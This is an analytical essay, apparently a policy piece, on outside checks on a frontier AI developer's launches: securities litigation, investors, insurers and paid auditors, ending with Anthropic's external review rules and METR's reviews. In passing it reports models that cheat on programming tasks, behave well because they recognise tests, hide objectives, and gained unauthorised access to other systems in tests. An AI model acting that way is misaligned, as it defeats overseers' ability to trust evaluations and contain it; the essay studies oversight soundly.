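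Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the registration statement that a company files before it sells shares to the public. A buyer who sues must show that something important in the statement was false or misleading when it took effect, and that their shares came from that sale, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. Rule 10b-5 also covers later statements, such as annual reports, but investors must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that the deception caused their loss.

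Vague statements rarely lead to liability. In 2022 a federal appeals court considered it ordinary optimism for a dental company to call China a "great growth market" (Keystone). A court dismissed a suit by Tesla's investors over its claims about self-driving cars because many of the statements were predictions, were vague praise such as "superhuman", or came with adequate warnings (Daily Journal). But when General Motors' investors challenged statements about its driverless taxi service, Cruise, a court let part of the case proceed (Law360, 2026).

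Investors who sue also need detailed evidence. In a driverless-car case that Alston & Bird (2025) described, investors alleged that the cars drove erratically but didn't address whether human drivers do the same. By these standards, "we take safety seriously" is almost useless to a plaintiff. A statement such as "we test every model for hacking ability before release" would help much more, because it is either true or false.

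Investors have a harder time winning a lawsuit if the company warned them of the risk. Federal law protects predictions that come with meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, but judges apply a similar principle to them. A warning protects a company much less if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Alphabet found a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network in 2018 and kept referring investors to older, general warnings. A federal appeals court revived the investors' lawsuit in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

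### What Anthropic told its investors

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might improve faster than its safety measures. It also warned that it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, because they have become better at hiding their objectives, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

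Anthropic seems to have learned from cases like Alphabet's. It wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. An investor who loses money after a similar incident will struggle to claim that Anthropic hid the danger.

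Other warnings could help a risk officer. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft, and that safety measures may slow its progress and affect revenue (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). After that disclosure, a chief executive can't easily argue that a two-month delay would expose the company to a lawsuit. But Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI. A risk officer who wanted to stop that work would be challenging the plan investors had funded.

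According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), Anthropic also said that before a launch its Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers, and that the results may lead the company to delay or withhold the model. If Anthropic had been skipping that analysis, the description would have been false when the registration statement took effect on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). But if a chief executive skipped the analysis the following spring, that wouldn't make the earlier description false. For a claim over that, investors would need a later statement that repeated the description, and proof that Anthropic knew it was false or was reckless.

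If a risk officer warns in a memo that the company is about to do the opposite of what it told investors, the memo could later serve as proof that the statement was not an honest mistake. The law firm Cooley (2026) points out that new state laws make this kind of conflict more likely, because companies now publish detailed safety documents alongside their financial ones. Someone has to check that the two sets of documents agree, and the risk officer is a natural choice. But cautious lawyers may tell the officer to put less in writing.

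Damages under securities law depend on investors' losses. Under Section 11, they can't exceed the amount by which the shares later fall below the offer price. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price on the first day, so the price could then fall by a quarter before anyone had a Section 11 loss. Harm to the public affects damages only if it lowers the share price. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues for a second prospectus that would cover risks to everyone else.

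Others can still use AI companies' frank warnings against them. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups, which were not suing as investors, asked a California court to stop Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups cited the companies' own statements about the danger (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

Anthropic's outside shareholders can also sue to enforce the Long-Term Benefit Trust's agreement, which the company filed with its prospectus. According to Sharma, they can do so only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep holding them throughout the lawsuit. That stake would cost tens of billions of dollars, and nobody who first bought shares in the public sale could qualify before November 2027.

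### The Equator Principles

Outside AI, banks have tried attaching safety conditions to financing for projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. In 2003 ten banks launched the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard that more than 120 financial institutions have since adopted. It covers project finance for projects costing at least $10 million, as well as some other large loans.

The bank first grades the project by how much harm it could do. For the most dangerous projects, the borrower must assess the harm, plan how to limit it, consult the people affected and give them a way to complain. An independent consultant reviews this work. The borrower then promises in the loan contract to follow the plan and report on it regularly. If the borrower breaks this promise and doesn't fix the breach within an agreed period, the bank may choose to use its remedies under the contract, but the principles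 give local people no right to make it act.

Studies suggest that the standard has had some influence on banks, but they provide less evidence about the projects. Scholtens and Dam (2007), in *Banking on the Equator*, found that the banks that adopted it were larger and had stronger social and environmental policies than others, and that their share prices didn't react significantly. They concluded that banks mainly used it to signal responsible conduct. As with bank risk officers, though, careful banks may have been more likely to sign. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, argued more hopefully that banks that had signed partly for show came under pressure to do what they had said.

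The Dakota Access oil pipeline tested the Equator Principles in 2016. Most of the banks that financed it had adopted the principles, but the Standing Rock Sioux tribe argued that the pipeline threatened its water. For projects in rich countries, the principles then relied largely on national law. ING and some other banks sold their parts of the loan in 2017, but the pipeline still opened. Members tightened the rules for projects in rich countries in 2020. Four of the largest American banks, including Citigroup, one of the founders, left in 2024.

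Only part of this would carry over to AI. A lender financing a dam pays in stages and is repaid from the dam's revenue, so it has a reason to watch the project and a way to stop it. Anthropic raises most of its money for the whole company and already holds far more than it needs for a single launch. Data centres are a better fit, because developers often finance them with separate loans. Lenders could require the company that rents the computers to follow its safety framework. But they would have to judge a model's dangers, which is harder than inspecting a pipeline route, and withholding payments for a data centre wouldn't stop the company from releasing a finished model.

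### Whether diversified owners should want caution

A fund that owns shares in every listed company has a reason to be more careful than an AI company's founders. To take invented figures, suppose the fund owns 5% of each company, and an early launch would earn one AI company $6 billion, $4 billion of it from rivals the fund also owns. The fund's share of the net gain is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million. If the launch also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that destroys $5 trillion of share value, the fund's expected loss is $250 million, so it should prefer to wait. An investor whose only holding is the AI company, worth $1 trillion, should prefer to launch, because the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion, against a gain of $6 billion. The fund can reach its conclusion by considering only its own clients' interests.

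Diversified investors have done little to slow AI companies. The big fund managers have become less willing to support environmental and social proposals, and the largest private investments seem to have come without safety conditions. Fund managers earn fees on the assets they hold, so they bear only a small part of their clients' losses, and opposing a company's board can bring political trouble. Before SpaceX went public in June 2026, former OpenAI staff and several nonprofits warned that the poor safety record of its AI business, xAI, could complicate the offering (*Former OpenAI Staffers Warn*). SpaceX still raised $75 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), reportedly the most it had hoped for.

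Competition for investors may even speed up releases. In September 2026, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its share sale to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive had just called for an industry-wide slowdown.

The best evidence that investors may accept a delay is the market's reaction on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 7% at the opening, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). At a valuation of about a trillion dollars, that gain was roughly $70 billion, while six weeks of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate was under $8 billion. A risk officer could fairly use this to argue that a delay need not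 alarm shareholders. But this was one morning's trading, and investors may have been reacting to the regulation Amodei proposed the same day, or to rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking. They also knew that the chief executive had chosen the delay and that Anthropic already had a leading model on sale.

Sharma suggests that the finance chief work out what a 90-day delay would cost before the board approves a launch. Investors could ask for this without taking a view on any particular model. The estimate would cover computing bills, obligations to customers and executives' pay. If the risk officer then asked for a two-month delay, the directors would already have seen what a delay would cost.

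## What insurers have required, in AI and in older industries

An insurer should be a more dependable ally than an investor for a risk officer who wants to delay a launch. Investors share in the profit from launching early, while an insurer collects a fixed premium and pays out if something goes wrong. Insurers have pushed companies to be more careful since the age of steam, but they have had little chance to do so at frontier AI companies, which seem to carry very little insurance for their size.

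### How an insurer can influence a company

Suppose an insurer estimates that a company has a 2% chance each year of losing a $50 million lawsuit. The expected loss is $1 million, so the insurer charges somewhat more than that. If a new safeguard halves that chance, the insurer can cut the premium by about $500,000. The risk officer can then tell the finance chief that a safeguard costing $300,000 would pay for itself within a year.

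An insurer can also inspect the company and demand repairs before it renews the policy. It can exclude a dangerous activity, which leaves the company to pay for any harm, or refuse cover altogether. Refusal can stop a business. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for Iranian oil shipments. Nearly all major oil terminals turn away uninsured tankers, so Iran's exports fell sharply. The example comes from CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a policy paper from a Washington think tank.

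A company can also lose its cover by misstating its safeguards to its insurer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The customer soon agreed to the cancellation. If an AI company has told its insurer that every model passes a safety review, a risk officer can point out that the company might lose its cover if it skips one.

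To influence a company's safeguards, an insurer must be able to estimate losses, because otherwise it can't tell how much a safeguard is worth. The law must also make the company pay for the harm it does, or the company has no liability to insure. And the company must need the cover. Tanker owners need it because terminals won't admit uninsured tankers, but a company with plenty of cash and no such requirement can pay its own claims.

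### Steam boilers

Boilers met these conditions well. Early ones often exploded, and in April 1865 an explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,100 people on the Mississippi. The next year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers examined the boilers it covered, and it spent a large part of its premiums on their work. An owner who ignored their advice could lose the policy.

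An engineer could find corrosion or a faulty valve in an afternoon, and explosions were common enough for an insurer to estimate how often they happened. An explosion also wrecked the owner's factory, so owners wanted cover even where injured workers had little hope of suing.

But the engineers could influence only the owners who bought insurance. By a commonly cited count, North America had at least 10,000 boiler explosions between 1870 and 1910, and more than 1,300 a year by the end of that period. The number of boilers was also growing quickly, so insured boilers may have become safer even as total explosions rose. Explosions became much rarer after states made construction standards compulsory, starting with Massachusetts in 1907. Insurers' engineers helped write the national code that followed, and many states still accept an insurer's inspector in place of their own.

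### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI, because a small number of companies run a technology whose worst accident could cost more than they own. According to CSIS, private insurers would not cover nuclear plants at any price the utilities could pay, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act now requires an operator to buy $500 million of liability cover for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Each utility could therefore lose money if another's carelessness causes a large accident.

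After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers damage to the plants, and it charges less for plants with good grades. INPO also reveals the grades at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, and embarrassment in front of peers may motivate them more than the premium does.

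The plants became more reliable. A typical American reactor had roughly seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO, let alone from premiums.

One case suggests the regulator mattered a great deal. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees described how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's directors for changes, and the utility's two most senior executives left in 1988. Rees concluded that INPO's authority depended heavily on having the NRC in the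 background.

AI companies could set up their own version of INPO without waiting for a law, but no regulator like the NRC would back it. They would also find it harder to share information than American utilities did in the 1980s. Those utilities were mostly regional monopolies and lost little by showing one another their operating problems, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods.

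### Cyber insurance

The first insurance policies against hacking appeared in the late 1990s. Applicants now fill in long questionnaires about their security. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, credits these questionnaires with raising standards across industry.

Researchers have found weaker effects. In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) studied insurers' filings with American state regulators and found that some insurers charged small businesses a flat rate regardless of their security. CSIS also summarises a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurance largely failed as a regulator. Insurers competed on price and coverage, and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. By reimbursing ransom payments, they arguably financed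 further attacks.

Cyber insurers became stricter after ransomware losses mounted. American cyber premiums more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021, according to the broker Marsh, and many insurers began refusing customers who didn't use multi-factor authentication. Insurers had real influence then, but it came two decades into the market, and prices later fell as competition returned. A risk officer who fears a single catastrophic release can't wait for insurers to respond to a series of claims.

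### Whether insurers make good regulators

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the best-known case for insurers as private regulators. It argues that in some areas insurers could do part of the government's job better than the government. They can know more about a risk than officials do, the paper argues, because they see claims from thousands of customers, and competition gives them a reason to use that knowledge. An insurer that misjudges a danger loses its own money. It can also change its terms at the next renewal, while a legislature may need years to change a law.

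In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Abraham and Schwarcz replied that insurers usually do much less than this theory predicts. An insurer that pays for research into which precautions work may see competitors copy the results, and one that asks hard questions may lose customers to one that doesn't. Insurers can also profit from dangerous customers if the premiums are high enough, and they have no financial reason to care about harm that a policy excludes or that exceeds its limit.

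Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the market for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when someone sues a company's leaders personally. In *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), they found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor the companies they covered. This insurance should otherwise be especially useful to a risk officer, since it protects the people who decide on a launch. Insurers can even make things worse. According to the OECD piece, before the 2008 crisis they guaranteed complex securities they didn't understand, which made them more attractive to investors.

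The record fits Abraham and Schwarcz's argument better. Boiler insurance is the strongest evidence for the other side, but boilers are cheap to inspect and their failures are frequent and limited in size. Insurers judging a new frontier model have none of those advantages.

### Businesses that use AI

Most of the evidence on AI insurance concerns businesses that use AI, such as a hospital with a chatbot, rather than the companies that develop it. Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so by default they may cover the harm it causes. Insurers call this "silent" cover and have started trying to remove it.

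The Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording that underlies about 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to an estimate in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In January 2026 its optional exclusions for generative AI began taking effect. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three forms:

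| Form | What it removes when generative AI causes the harm |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation), from general liability policies |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury, from general liability policies |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, from cover for a company's products and completed work |

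W. R. Berkley wrote an exclusion for directors' and officers' policies, among others, that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that this wording would let the insurer refuse to pay merely because the person suing had claimed that AI was involved.

By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, The Information reported. Not all of those insurers planned to use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no plans to use it. In July, someone who helped write the standard forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. In September, most insurers' wording still didn't address AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability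 policies, and most clients hadn't checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

A blanket exclusion removes cover from a well-run hospital and a reckless one alike, so the only reason it gives a business to be careful is the threat of paying its own losses. To reward caution, an insurer has to offer cover on conditions, and a few specialists do. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI does worse. Beazley's underwriters ask how a company governs its AI before they cover it. But the chief executive of Testudo, a start-up, told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour from broad facts about the customer's business and its AI supplier. That is hardly enough time to find out whether the customer follows its own safety procedures.

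Specialist policies are also small. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

If more businesses lose their insurance cover, they might demand safer models or better terms from developers, which would indirectly help a developer's risk officer. So far developers have had more bargaining power. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months. Anthropic's terms are comparable, though both companies protect customers against copyright claims. Large customers have often refused suppliers' terms in other markets, but they routinely accept these because there are so few frontier developers to choose from, according to CSIS.

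### Cover for companies that build frontier models

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. Semafor noted that some of the newspaper's sources gave a lower figure. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims and discussed creating a "captive", an insurance company that it would own, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*.

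Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied, and its insurance didn't cover the full amount (Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic warned investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig (2026), *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity (Nolan) or the expertise (EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*) to cover a catastrophe.

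Insurers have good reasons to limit what they offer. They normally rely on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated, so that everyone's premiums cover the losses of a few, but a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Past losses are little help in setting a price because they vary so much, from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed after its chatbot misinformed a customer to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Developers also know far more about their models than any insurer does. When a developer restricts access to its most dangerous model, underwriters can't test it, and the broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that they were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

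A captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, would solve a developer's accounting problem but wouldn't give the risk officer outside support. If the chief executive ignores a condition in the policy, the company can have its own insurer waive the breach. An outside insurer could still have some influence if the captive paid it to take on part of the risk, a common arrangement known as reinsurance.

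Directors' and officers' insurance might be more useful. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for it. Directors have a personal reason to want this insurance, because Delaware law generally stops a company from reimbursing them when they settle a lawsuit brought on the company's behalf. An insurer could require directors to hear the risk officer's objections before each launch as a condition of cover, though Baker and Griffith's findings suggest that it probably won't.

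### A day and a half of revenue

Suppose Anthropic had the $300 million of insurance cover that OpenAI reportedly has, and its insurer threatened to withdraw it if the company released a model over the risk officer's objection. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $183 million a day. The table shows how long Anthropic would take to bring in various sums at that rate.

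| Sum | Time to bring it in |
|---|---|
| $50 million, the top of the range for specialist policies | About 6½ hours |
| $300 million, OpenAI's reported maximum cover | About 39 hours |
| $1.5 billion, Anthropic's copyright settlement | About 8 days |
| $16 billion, roughly the American nuclear liability pool | About 88 days |

Most of a company's revenue goes on costs, so profit is a better measure of what it can spare. At the adjusted operating margin of 11% that Mowshowitz gives, $300 million is about 15 days' profit. Anthropic's expected loss from going without the cover would be smaller than $300 million, because it would collect the full limit only if it had a claim that large. If the chance of that were 5% a year, the cover would be worth about $15 million a year, or two hours of revenue, and Anthropic would save the premium.

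The threat would hardly affect the override inequality. Even if the company counted the whole $300 million as a loss, an override would cost only that much more, while launching two months early would gain it $6 billion in the more expensive of the earlier examples. Anthropic could also replace the cover with a fraction of a percent of its $131 billion in cash.

Losing cover could still hurt an AI developer if its customers required it to be insured. Businesses often refuse to deal with suppliers who can't prove they are insured, and a bank or hospital group might cancel a contract worth far more than the policy. That would give the developer's insurer some of the power that insurers have over oil tanker owners. But customers who already accept a developer's limits on liability seem unlikely to require insurance.

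### Losses larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it owns, so the prospect of a lawsuit doesn't make it take full account of a disaster that would bankrupt it. Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Liability insurance normally has a limit too, usually far below the value of the company.

Suppose a launch carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 trillion disaster, as in the invented example of the diversified fund. The expected harm is $5 billion, so a safeguard that halved the chance would be worth $2.5 billion to the public. An insurer with a $300 million limit expects to pay out only $300,000, so the same safeguard is worth $150,000 to it. The insurer would sensibly focus on copyright claims, which are smaller but far more likely.

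Governments can require AI companies to carry more insurance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called on them to mandate liability insurance, as they do for nuclear power. Neither California's nor New York's new law on frontier AI requires it. Compulsory insurance would give insurers the power to keep a developer from operating, but only if some insurer were willing to sell it. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop to pay for the largest losses. That might persuade insurers to enter the market, but they would no longer bear the losses they most need to worry about.

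Even the nuclear arrangements leave the largest accidents mostly uninsured. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen (then nearly $200 billion), more than ten times the American pool.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests making companies pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that nobody could have paid for. The break-in at Hugging Face might have been such a case. Under this rule, insurers would have more reason to care about near misses if their policies covered punitive damages, which some states forbid. The proposal would also depend on courts estimating the chance of a disaster that hadn't happened.

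*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier AI companies insure one another. Their mutual insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. Dattani co-founded a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the market's growth. But the proposal does address one weakness of ordinary insurance, since engineers from a rival developer would understand a frontier model and an ordinary insurer's underwriters may not. Each member would also have money at stake in the others' launches, as American nuclear utilities have in one another's reactors.

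Such a mutual could help a risk officer if members had to tell it about the officer's objections and faced a large extra charge for ignoring them. But the companies would have to agree to those terms, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave and pay its own claims. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, can't leave the Price-Anderson pool and keep their operating licences.

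## How well outside auditors perform when the company pays them

Most insurers and directors can't judge for themselves how dangerous a frontier model is, but they could rely on an outside auditor. However, the developer decides which outsiders may examine its models, and sometimes pays them, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Economists have measured the effect of this incentive in other industries, and the strongest evidence comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

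### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures the plant's air and water pollution and reports the results to the state's pollution regulator, which can close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. For years each plant chose and paid its own auditor, often at a price too low to cover proper measurements.

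Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested an alternative for two years on 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed the rules there:

- A random draw decided which auditor visited which plant.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, set high enough to pay for the work.
- Independent engineers returned to a sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and repeated the measurements.

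In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The engineers also measured emissions under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under those rules reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true share was 59%. A clean report was therefore very weak evidence that a plant complied. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. That is at least 56% of the plants that passed, compared with 59% of all plants.

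Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. If that reduction applied to the same 100 plants, about 10 of the 51 that passed would be over the limit, or one in five. Many auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new rules while still misreporting figures under the old ones. Since these were the same people, the difference came from the incentives.

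Duflo and colleagues found that emissions then fell at the plants with the new audits, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and that the biggest polluters made most of the cuts. The legal limits had not changed, so better information was enough to change what the plants did.

However, the experiment changed several rules together, so it can't show which mattered most. It also had the backing of a regulator, the state's pollution board, which approved the changes and joined the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Plants knew that an official with the power to close them would read the honest reports. In a later experiment in Gujarat, the same economists arranged for the board to inspect some plants about twice as often. Average pollution hardly fell because the board reserved its harsh penalties for extreme violations, so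 more scrutiny seems to do little about violations that go unpunished.

### Factories and bonds

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had visited that factory before, and when the team had less training or experience.

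This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because nobody measured the true number of violations and the suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories. But the result about repeat visits is worrying for AI, where a handful of organisations repeatedly examine the same few companies.

In another study of factory audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved conditions more when they faced a greater risk of public exposure and when their customers cared more about that exposure. Well-trained auditors with a cooperative approach also helped. Public exposure can therefore partly substitute for a regulator, provided that someone the company depends on is paying attention.

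Credit ratings allow a comparison because the two main agencies switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue bonds at different times. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly on bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, though bad forecasts of house prices probably explain much of that.

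A rater paid by the companies it rates can do better work when it has a competitor with different incentives. Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's, which is paid this way, gave more informative ratings of a company after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating that company too. Accountants who audit listed American companies are also paid by their clients, but since 2002 a committee of independent directors has had to hire them, and a public oversight board inspects their work.

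### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic must commission an outside review only when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The company first concluded that it had crossed that threshold in November 2026, so every earlier review was voluntary. Its next Risk Report may be the first to require an outside review. This is debatable, because the rule applies to a model that crosses the threshold, while Anthropic attributed the crossing to its overall rate of progress.

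The Anthropic policy in force since July 2026 requires reviewers who understand how tests of a model can mislead. They should also have a reason to be candid, which excludes teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there, but they can be friends.

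Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but since April 2026 it has needed the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. The trustees can also request a public or private review that the policy wouldn't otherwise require. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not done so for the August 2026 Risk Report, and wants them to request one next time. This power gives the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) little help if the trustees never use it.

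Anthropic gives reviewers nearly everything and may withhold a passage only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It also expects to spend time answering their questions. The reviewers assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and recommend ways to reduce risk. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The reviewer receives a Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust getting it, after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, and has 30 days to comment publicly. The outside opinion therefore usually arrives after the decision. Anthropic would like reviews to finish before the board and the Trust see the report, and says it may require this later. The order matters most when a report needs the trustees' approval, because they could refuse to vote until the reviewer had finished.

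About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check could establish whether the RSO signed a report, but not whether signing it was the right decision. Anthropic hasn't promised to publish the result, and the policy doesn't require the company to respond to a critical review or delay anything because of one.

### What METR disputed, and what Anthropic changed

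Most of the published reviews come from METR, a nonprofit that doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

METR's first review of 2026 concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of people who relied on it. Anthropic sent METR an unredacted report on 11 February. METR asked more than two dozen questions and returned a draft two weeks later. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR thought the model might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and pointed to bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, for example, the model cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs.

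Anthropic revised its report within a week of receiving the draft, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. Most of these concerned unclear or missing arguments. METR's main doubts about the alignment tests remained. It also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal use of its programming tool instead of about 10%.

The second review was harsher. Anthropic's February Risk Report had rated the danger from automated research as very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) listed several problems with that survey. When employees were asked how likely it was that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the lowest answer they could choose was "less than 50%". Anthropic individually contacted the five employees who first gave a more worrying answer.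 One of them never gave a direct answer, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, and because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without anyone reporting that it had automated a field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and add a missing qualification. Its larger objections remained, including that AI could dramatically speed up research without replacing the researchers. Anthropic did cross its threshold in November on the basis of speed.

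METR's candour is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company that controls its access, but weaker evidence that it would do so when a lot of money is at stake, because both times METR agreed with the conclusion that let Anthropic carry on. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of either review, though it asked for only one small rewording across the two.

Both reviews also used a model's uneventful release as evidence that it was safe, which a risk officer can't do before a launch. Neither review was fast enough to settle a dispute over a launch. The first took 29 days from delivery to publication, and the second took 63.

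An outside review covers only what the reviewer examines. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate its models. Its February Risk Report hadn't considered those platforms, and Anthropic raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR had not reviewed the report's sections on biological and chemical weapons. Someone who knew only that METR had "reviewed the Risk Report" could easily have been more reassured than METR intended.

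### Outside testing at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has looser rules on outside testing. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI arranges outside tests of a model's dangerous abilities if it decides that a launch warrants them and suitable testers are available. No body equivalent to the Trust approves the choice of tester or can ask for a review that management doesn't want. A risk officer who wanted outside testing would have to persuade the leaders who decide whether to launch.

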